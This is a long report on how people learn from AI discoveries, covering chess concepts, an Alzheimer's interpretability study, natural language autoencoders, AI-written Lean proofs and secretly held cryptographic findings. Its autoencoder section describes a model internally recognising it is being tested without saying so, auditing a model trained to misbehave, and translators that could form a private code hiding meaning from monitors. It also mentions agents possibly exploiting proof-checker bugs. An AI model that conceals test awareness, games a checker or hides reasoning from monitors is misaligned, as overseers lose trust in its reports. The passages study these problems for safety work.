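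Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated 20 generations of 20 players on a computer to find out when a discovery fails to survive. It died out when it was hard to pass on, and fared even worse when learners could not tell who was performing well, either because they paid too little attention to scores or because luck affected the scores too much. In pilot experiments with people, participants found simple strategies without a machine's help, and strategies that required a long and exact series of moves were too difficult to learn. The experimenters adjusted the final game until it fell between these extremes.

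In much of science, feedback is slower and less reliable than in the game. A player who tried the machine's strategy saw a higher score within minutes, but a doctor who adopted an AI's unusual way of choosing treatments might wait years for results, which would depend heavily on which patients she saw. The simulations suggest that people could lose a good method under those conditions even if it was easy to teach.

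### Looking inside a scientific model

Brinkmann and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, despite its success, has so far not given people a new intuition for how proteins fold. When people learn little from watching a model's output, they may learn more from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the model's internal activity represents.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a test of this idea on a medical model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined Pleiades, a model that another company, Prima Mente, had trained on human DNA and methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, which is fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood. The model's diagnoses were good, but nobody knew which properties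 of the fragments it relied on.

Goodfire's researchers began by training simple programs, called probes, to predict known properties of a fragment from the model's activity. The probes predicted length and methylation accurately, and position in the genome less well. This showed what information the activity contained, but not what the model used. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks up a model's activity into separate features, and traced which features most influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, as it does in the existing literature on Alzheimer's.

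They turned this clue into a single score that a person could read. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that were most consistently useful, and combined them using a standard statistical formula. They developed the score on 81 people from a study at Oxford University and tested it on 25 people from a separate group.

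The results on the separate group use AUROC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient than to a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the formula used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
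| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The finding held up on independent data, but only narrowly. An independent test was essential because searching 2,478 candidates in 81 people will turn up some that fit by luck. The lower end of the range for fragment length is just above 0.5. The range also overlaps widely with the one for methylation, so 25 people are too few to establish that length is the better signal. The combined formula did no better than guessing on patients with Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that it detects Alzheimer's specifically rather than brain disease in general.

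Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability can show which features drive a model's predictions, but not whether those features reflect the disease or a quirk in how a hospital collected the samples. The network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk had also found a real pattern in its data. Goodfire reports that validation in larger groups is under way, and GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time.

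If the finding holds up, people will have learned from the model that the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood carry information about Alzheimer's. That fact can be stated in a sentence, and it was easy to learn because cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection. The model supplied a new connection between familiar concepts. This helped researchers choose where to look among a vast number of possible signals, but the knowledge was easier to transfer than what the chess lessons taught. The clue and short formula that people gain also don't capture everything Pleiades does when it makes a diagnosis.

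### What share of a model's knowledge people could learn

These studies can't show whether the chess concepts and the Alzheimer's signal are typical of the knowledge in models or just the easiest part for people to learn, because each study selected for knowledge that people could learn. Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that another program could learn from examples. Brinkmann and colleagues designed their game so that people could learn the winning strategy. Goodfire recognised its nine features because they matched a property that biologists already measure, and a feature that matched nothing would have been much harder to turn into a test. The Go players learned what they could, and the study provides no way to count what they missed.

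The surviving chess concepts show that people can learn some of what a model knows, but they don't show how much. The 97.6% that failed the teaching test is not the share beyond human reach, because many of those concepts may have been ideas that players already had or that applied to only one position, and the pupil at that stage was a program. The search was also limited to concepts that take the form of a single direction in the network's activity, so it could not find any that the network represents in a more complicated way. Working out the real share would require a list of everything the model knows, including the parts that people don't yet have the ideas to recognise.

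A complete account of a model's mechanisms might supply such a list. Several leading research groups hoped for years to produce one, but they have become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where a full account had proved difficult. His team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people have less of it to read.

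Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers gave up on studying networks directly because they misread the early evidence. The best-known example was a neuron (a small unit of a network) in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Such cases persuaded many researchers that networks pack unrelated ideas together arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes them to flaws in the design of early models and weak tools for studying them. He reports that after ordinary design improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer of such a model are easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also thinks that people can now understand most neurons in models with trillions of parameters.

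He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, the missing list may be more attainable than Lindsey's team expects. But labeling each neuron would not be enough, because a skill like AlphaZero's depends on how large numbers of neurons work together over a sequence of moves.

### Translating internal activity into text

A less complete approach has made faster progress. Researchers train a language model to describe in ordinary words what another model's activity represents at a given moment. Lindsey reports that this translation is proving tractable and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but that it is not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary safeguard.

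The leading version is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out the original list. As Anthropic explains in its own summary, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong directly. Instead, the training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activations. If h is the original list, the score is

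similarity = cos(h, reconstructor(verbalizer(h)))

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. A description with no relevant information would lead to a poor reconstruction and a low score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's activity indicated that it was being tested, though it had not written this. They confirmed these cases with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the translator did better than those without it.

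However, good reconstruction does not guarantee that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training never directly rewards faithfulness. It could in principle produce a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, in which a phrase reliably stands for some pattern of activity but does not mean what an English reader would expect. The score also covers the whole description at once. Suppose the enzyme agent's translator produced the description "planning the cold tests first, because the protein falls apart when heated, and worried about the budget". The first two claims might be enough for a good reconstruction even if the third was made up. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) emphasizes this problem and asks what the overall score indicates about each claim.

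A tester therefore has to check more than the overall score. One useful check is to compare each reconstruction with activations from unrelated text, because any two sets of activations from the same model may be somewhat similar. A tester could also delete or reverse a single claim in the description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If removing the claim about the budget worry made no difference, there would be little reason to believe it. A more demanding test is to change the model's activity in the way the description implies and see whether its behaviour changes to match, much as Schut and colleagues did when they pushed AlphaZero towards a known concept.

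Researchers can also plant the answer in advance. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests of whether a translator can bring out knowledge that a model has but does not reveal, detect that a misleading hint influenced an answer, and catch a model that has made something up without saying so. They improved the results by letting the translator draw on several layers and positions at once, and they also reduced its false claims. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but some of the auditing scores could fall if training continued.

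In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trace the translator's false claims partly to its reward. The reconstructor must produce a single best guess, so two descriptions can fit quite different ranges of possible activity and still get the same score. Their alternative rewards the translator for describing the whole range correctly. On three families of open models, including Switzerland's Apertus, it preserved the original method's usefulness and slowed the growth of invented claims, but did not eliminate them.

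How much this matters depends on what the translation is used for. A scientist can treat a translation as a suggestion and test it in the laboratory, as Goodfire did with fragment length, so an invented claim wastes an experiment. A company that uses translations to catch a dangerous model has no such check for what the translator leaves out. The method should therefore become useful for discovery before anyone can rely on it for safety.

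It may also work better for discoveries that people already have words for. The verbalizer starts as a copy of a language model that learned to write from human text, so it would probably do well with "short fragments of DNA suggest Alzheimer's". Even the experts who found AlphaZero's concepts struggled to put them into words, and the grandmasters learned them from chess positions. For knowledge like this, a good set of worked examples may teach people more than a paragraph of translation.

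## Can people keep up with what AI systems write? The case of mathematics

Researchers had to extract AlphaZero's concepts from its network before anyone could study them, whereas an AI-written proof already has every step on the page. If people still don't learn what such proofs contain, the reason must be that there is too much to read or that it is badly written. Mathematics is therefore the clearest test of knowledge that is written down but unread. A computer can also certify a proof that nobody understands, which removes most of the usual doubt about whether the AI is right.

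### What a Lean check establishes

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person might write a = 2m and b = 2n, so a + b = 2(m + n). In Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step, the proof must also supply the rule that allows factoring out the 2. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains thousands of such rules and theorems. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones.

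The kernel cannot check that a definition matches what people mean by a word. If someone carelessly defined an even number as one divisible by 1, the kernel would accept a proof that every whole number is even. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and long-time Lean user, therefore recommends in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that people ask four questions about any AI-written proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answers them for the most famous case.

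| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind? | The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement and not a different one? | Two independent tools compared the two and found an exact match |
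| Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The last question has become more pressing. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that for years people found very few bugs that could make a proof checker accept a false proof. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one rather than do the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless told to. He nevertheless built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result, provided that set theory is sound.

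The third question is easier to overlook. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage by Buzzard that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that the code always covered the main theorem would have been wrong about roughly one theorem in eight.

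A proof that passes all four tests is a verified finding, about as certain as anything people know, but people may not understand it.

### The four-colour theorem and Thurston's complaint

Mathematicians have had this argument before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that the smallest map needing more than four colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that it could not contain any of them.

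No person could go through the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that accepting the theorem meant changing what counts as a proof, because mathematicians would be relying on a kind of experiment. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) similarly describes earlier technology in general as moving mathematics towards the standards of natural science, which accepts well-run experiments as well as arguments.

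In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal version of the proof, which dealt with most of the worry about mistakes in the original programs, but it did not explain why four colours are enough. The geometer William Thurston had already argued in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that the real complaint was this lack of understanding, since few people seriously doubted the theorem. He measured success by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", a line quoted in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026).

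Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistake. In the 1970s he proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book, and wrote them up in a way that few outsiders could understand. Although the theorems were correct, they damaged the field. Other mathematicians began to leave it and to steer students away, even though Thurston thought it still had plenty of good problems. In his next area he put much more effort into teaching people to think as he did.

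In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further than Thurston, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and follow, and that it must give them insight. By that definition, the Riemann hypothesis has no proof yet, which seems an odd thing to say about a statement whose truth is no longer in serious doubt. Tao's wording is better. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after a formal check, which credits the proof with establishing the truth while recording that a human explanation is missing.

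### Ten results in August, hundreds in October

People had little trouble absorbing the year's first major AI result. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that nine leading mathematicians published a commentary with a streamlined human version. Within weeks others had improved the result, and four mathematicians used related techniques against another of Erdős's conjectures.

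On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each as solving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, notes that each cost less than $2,000 at the company's prices, although OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. OpenAI published Lean code for the results, a paper, and a document in which the model reconstructed how it had arrived at each proof.

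Henry Yuen was well placed to judge whether this was enough, because one of the ten was his own favourite problem. It concerns a game in which two players answer a referee's questions. The players share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. If they cannot always win a single round, their chance of winning every round shrinks as they play more rounds at once, and the problem is to find how quickly. In 2016 Yuen proved that it shrinks at least polynomially, for example like 1/n for n rounds. He suspected that it shrinks exponentially, for example like 0.9ⁿ. At 100 rounds, 1/n is 1% and 0.9ⁿ is about 0.003%.

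OpenAI's model proved the exponential version, starting where Yuen's earlier paper had stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumed the proof was correct and thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon. But he could not see why anyone would have tried this approach, or what else it might prove. The paper presenting the proof has pages of routine set-up, then introduces its crucial step in the fourth section "without any fuss or fanfare". Yuen found the model's account of its own reasoning interesting but opaque, and questioning ChatGPT for an hour frustrated him. He wrote that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

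Yuen, an expert who had worked on the problem for years, had only one paper to read. In early October OpenAI released 722 papers at once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's count of 377 separate results, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

The physicist Matt Strassler, writing on the blog aggregator Planet Musings (2026), called most of the papers "long, technical and extremely difficult to read" and said they seemed pretty useless in that form. He suspected that many were correct, but thought the world had too few experts to verify them all and turn them into something other people could use. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) shows that someone can check proofs without understanding them. McBurnett downloaded every Lean proof in the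 release and tested them all for consistency on his own computer, and he cheerfully admits that he understood none of them.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, an interactive site that Claude wrote at the biologist Casey Dunn's request, builds the function from a simple sum and then shows that a product over the prime numbers gives the same value:

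ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = the product, over all primes p, of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ)

Because the product uses only primes, facts about ζ are also facts about how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½, apart from well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

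On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper for people to read. He said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that three days later Alpöge said this figure had been a joke and most of the proof was probably unnecessary. The real length was about 60,000 pages.

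Suppose a mathematician read the code at ten seconds a line, for 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year:

17,000,000 lines × 10 seconds ≈ 47,200 hours ≈ 24 years

A mathematician who began at 40 would finish at about retirement age. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in 76,000 lines:

76,000 lines × 10 seconds ≈ 211 hours ≈ 5 weeks

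So in five days the reading time fell from most of a career to just over a month. The next day, the short version passed all the standard checks, which Rubinstein (2026) ran in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

These calculations measure the time it takes to look at every line. A line of routine algebra takes less than ten seconds to read, and one that contains a new idea takes far longer. Formal proofs also spell out much that a human author would leave to the reader. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes a measure of this called the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The shortest code isn't necessarily the easiest to follow. Sernau's group also posted an edition meant for reading, which has 300,000 lines and would take about five months at the same pace.

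### Efforts to explain the Riemann proof

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, they said they looked forward to the work of explaining its new ideas. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide to the proof the day after its release and a 265-page version the day after that, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide covers only the original zeta function and tries to present the argument in the style of classical number theory.

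Rubinstein's guide explains only part of the proof. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, which limits the size of a certain sum over powers of primes. It does not prove this inequality but reduces it to thirteen hypotheses, stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. A reader can see how the last part of the argument works and what the rest must prove, but must still rely on the Lean code for the hardest part. Rubinstein calls the guide a work in progress and lists what he has yet to write up.

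McBurnett, who kept a list of such projects until the end of November, also mentions Rubinstein's later 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account that identifies the steps taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links the argument to the code line by line. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

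This is very fast. Mathematicians took until 1997 to cut the four-colour proof to 633 arrangements, and a computer still had to check them. But neither Rubinstein's guide nor Adriazola's account is a complete proof that a person could follow, and Buzzard said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling the ideas to take years. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which suggests that few people are equipped to distil it.

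On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written entirely by a human. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. People could read this proof, which was wrong, but not the correct one it rivaled. The episode also shows that AI can help people get through a long text faster than any journal could, though they mostly learned that they didn't need to study it further.

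### A five-page answer in December

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described the result that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving straight lines through the origin. In ordinary three-dimensional space, every operator has some line or plane through the origin that it maps into itself. A rotation, for instance, leaves its axis in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar always holds in a Hilbert space of infinitely many dimensions, the setting for quantum mechanics. According to the blog, the paper shows with a counterexample that it does not. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and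 a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Five pages is very short for this subject. When the mathematician Per Enflo found a counterexample in a wider class of spaces in the 1970s, his paper ran to about 100 pages and did not appear in a journal until 1987, partly because it was so hard to referee. So an AI system's proof can be short even when it settles a famous problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also reports that some AI-generated proofs are short and elegant, although mathematicians complain about many of the others.

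The difference is partly due to the problems. Refuting a general claim takes only one counterexample and a reason why it works, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to cover infinitely many zeros. But Alpöge's remarks suggest that he also chose much of his proof's length, or at least made no effort to avoid it. Anthropic had an incentive to shorten the proof because it was getting worldwide attention, and nobody has that incentive for the four-hundredth paper in a bulk release.

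### The backlog rule

The number of results that nobody has read and understood grows whenever output exceeds absorption:

growth of the backlog = results produced − results absorbed

Suppose that an expert needs ten working days to understand one of OpenAI's October papers, and that 100 experts each spend one day a week on this. Together they can understand ten papers a week, or 500 in a 50-week year. If AI companies release 722 papers a year, the backlog grows by 222 a year. If better explanations halve the time needed, the experts can understand 1,000 a year and the backlog shrinks. But if the companies release 722 papers every month, the backlog grows by more than 7,600 a year even with the better explanations. Strassler fears that tens of thousands of such papers will appear each month and bring the mathematical sciences to a halt.

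Tao expects a backlog at every stage between a proof and a textbook. Proofs will arrive faster than anyone can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably, and readable papers faster than volunteer referees can review them. The slowest stage is what he calls canonicalization, in which mathematicians find the right proof rather than the first one, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students. He thinks this is also the most valuable stage and the one where AI can help least. Lean has greatly eased the verification backlog, so more proofs reach the later stages.

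The rule overstates the problem in one respect, because it counts every result equally. Most of the 722 papers may not be worth ten days of anyone's time, and mathematicians have always left much of their own literature unread. A good general theorem can also replace dozens of special cases, so people can absorb them all at once. The harm comes from leaving unread the papers whose ideas would change how people think, and nobody can identify those papers without reading at least some of the others.

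### People who learn from AI explanations

Some mathematicians find AI a good teacher. An anonymous early-career researcher, also on Planet Musings, had spent more than a year asking GPT to explain proofs step by step and thought it did "a phenomenal job". Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and solves Erdős problems in his spare time, told Quanta Magazine that he takes an idea from a language model, then digests, simplifies and generalises it. He says the resulting proofs are simpler and easier to read than ChatGPT's.

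Tests partly support them. In the second round of First Proof, which Tao describes, experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for exposition as well as correctness. For seven of the ten, at least one system's solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a complaint that even experts found the October papers hard to read. But when a colleague asked Claude to rewrite the one on the unique games conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, he got a better version. The complainant wondered why OpenAI had not done the same.

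These reports can be reconciled with Yuen's. The anonymous researcher wanted to know why each step follows, which models are good at explaining. Yuen could check the steps himself and wanted to know why anyone would take them. Tao has a similar complaint. He judges AI's record on exposition to be decidedly mixed because it often dwells on trivialities and hurries past whatever is new. He also worries about prose that is too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. A model could probably learn to mark the hard steps, but someone would have to make that a goal of its training.

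### What mathematicians propose

Many of the first responses were personal. The physicist Matt von Hippel observed that most contributors to "100+ reactions to 100+ solutions", a collection of mathematicians' thoughts on OpenAI's results, were asking how they themselves would withstand the change. The anonymous researcher had solved enough open problems with GPT Pro in a month for ten papers in one semester, but could find nobody to tell them whether publishing those papers would help or hurt a case for tenure.

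The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, from June 2026, has the widest support. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports more than 3,000 signatories. Its 23 recommendations include disclosing the use of AI, giving referees complete references and, where feasible, formal proofs, and keeping credit and responsibility with people. These measures would make each paper somewhat quicker to review but would do little to limit the number of papers.

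Tao's own rule would do more. He would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. If journals enforced this, the number of people able to explain results would limit how many were published. A company could still post hundreds of papers on its own site, as OpenAI did, so the backlog might build up outside the journals. Even then, it would help readers to know that there is at least one person they can question about each published result.

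The anonymous researcher would go further and abolish journals, arguing that AI can now produce endless good papers for anybody. Mathematicians would instead meet in workshops to work through AI results, and earn credit by presenting parts of them in person. This would test understanding directly, but it would favour people who can travel and speak well, and a workshop can cover only a few results at a time.

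Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026) believe that a coordinated effort to formalise mathematics in Lean could greatly expand what people can explore, but they fear that recent calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage. The two versions of the Riemann proof illustrate this concern, since both are correct but one is more than 200 times as long as the other.

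All these plans need people who can absorb the results, and there could be fewer of them in future. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because AI now solves them. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, fears that fewer people will spend years acquiring deep expertise, and that within a decade or two the literature could expand enormously without any human community that truly understands it. Something similar happened in the study of foliations in the 1970s, when newcomers stayed away because one man seemed to be solving everything.

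At the Harvard summit on Math Research in the Age of AI in October, 32 mathematicians discussed who will stay in the field. The organisers asked departments to act immediately on the summit's suggestions for review and hiring, and to begin rethinking how they evaluate research, partly for the sake of students and young colleagues. They accept that this may temporarily give faculty more work. Tao wants the profession to give less prestige to proving things first and more to explaining, refereeing and organising results. A young mathematician who spent two years turning Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses into theorems that people can follow would be doing some of the most useful work in the field, but might not get tenure for it under the old rules.

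## Do AI discoveries reach the public record?

OpenAI's October papers overwhelmed mathematicians, but anyone could download them. Other AI discoveries become public late, only in part, or not at all. Nobody outside the companies can count these, so most of the evidence comes from cases where a secret came out or somebody admitted to keeping one.

Some discoveries become public almost immediately. During the football World Cup final in July 2026, Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, tweeted that he had used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. He linked to calculations that anyone could run, and *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) reports that Terence Tao and others were writing about the result within a day. It was short, brought credit to Alpöge and his employer, and could not hurt anybody. A company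 has more reason to hesitate to publish a discovery that is dangerous or profitable.

### A quantum attack that leaked before its release

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore approved replacements, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The security of both depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model found a new quantum attack on some of these problems.

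Anthropic did not publish the attack immediately. On 16 November it privately showed the results to several cryptographers. They later described this in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel formed around that time. Rumours spread for the next two weeks, and some people on social media wrongly claimed that the results broke RSA, a widely used encryption method.

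The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Hundreds of people attacked him for spreading rumours, and one demanded that his university fire him. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) replied that he had only refused to lie when readers of his blog asked what he had heard. He had distinguished the existence of a discovery, which he was almost sure of, from wilder stories that he could neither trace nor dismiss.

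The title leaked next. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of it, a short code calculated from the text, which would let him prove later that he had already known the title. Nobody can work backwards from a good hash to the text, but anyone can check whether a given text produces the same code. A paper's title is easy to guess if one knows roughly what the paper is about, and Michael DeBono had Gemini and Claude Fable try plausible titles until one matched.

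Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. One describes the attack, and the other three support the security of lattice encryption. The attack is "quasi-polynomial", which means that its cost grows much more slowly than an exponential cost as the problem gets bigger. If n is the size of the problem, typical examples are:

exponential: 2ⁿ

quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n)

When n doubles from 256 to 512, exponential running time rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps, while quasi-polynomial running time rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. These figures leave out the attack's enormous overheads. CIRG calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the two standards, and called the attack "galactic". The standards also gain strength by using more components of size 256 rather than larger components, so the slower growth does not apply to them directly.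 The panel expected people to improve the attack but advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. Three days later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and remained confident in the standards.

Aaronson could not see why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours started, since it posed no imminent threat. In hindsight, he is probably right about the last few days of the delay. But the private briefing allowed independent experts to publish an assessment on the same day as the papers. Without that assessment, a headline about AI breaking the next generation of encryption could have led companies to abandon a sensible upgrade. The two-week delay was also short by the standards of academic publishing.

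The papers became public before anyone fully understood them. Anthropic supplied Lean proofs, but on 1 December Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that no outside mathematician had yet worked through the arguments, and that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. The previously withheld findings were now public and verified, but cryptographers still had to learn them.

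### The weaknesses that stayed secret

On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they did not name the systems. It was unclear whether they were referring to the lattice papers.

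Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that there was a new and valid discovery, separate from Anthropic's research, that concerned other algorithms. He had learned of it through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he referred questions to the NSA about who made the discovery and why its details were secret.

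In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption. They said they had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were.

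Experts were left to look for clues. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026), describes several of their reactions. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had flagged and inferred that an ordinary computer might be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one of these curves was "broken", a word cryptographers use even for weaknesses far too small to exploit. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes other people speculating that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Soghoian worries that such panic will lead organisations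 to rush to replace their encryption without proper planning or testing, and take down important systems.

There is a good case for withholding the attack. A mathematical weakness cannot be fixed with a small patch, so everyone has to switch to different algorithms, and publishing the method before they do would help attackers. But the attack would have to stay secret until the switch is complete. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The attack seems unlikely to stay secret for four years, because two companies found weaknesses of this kind within months of each other, and they point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Naming the affected algorithms while withholding the attack would help organisations decide what to replace first,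 though it would also tell attackers where to look.

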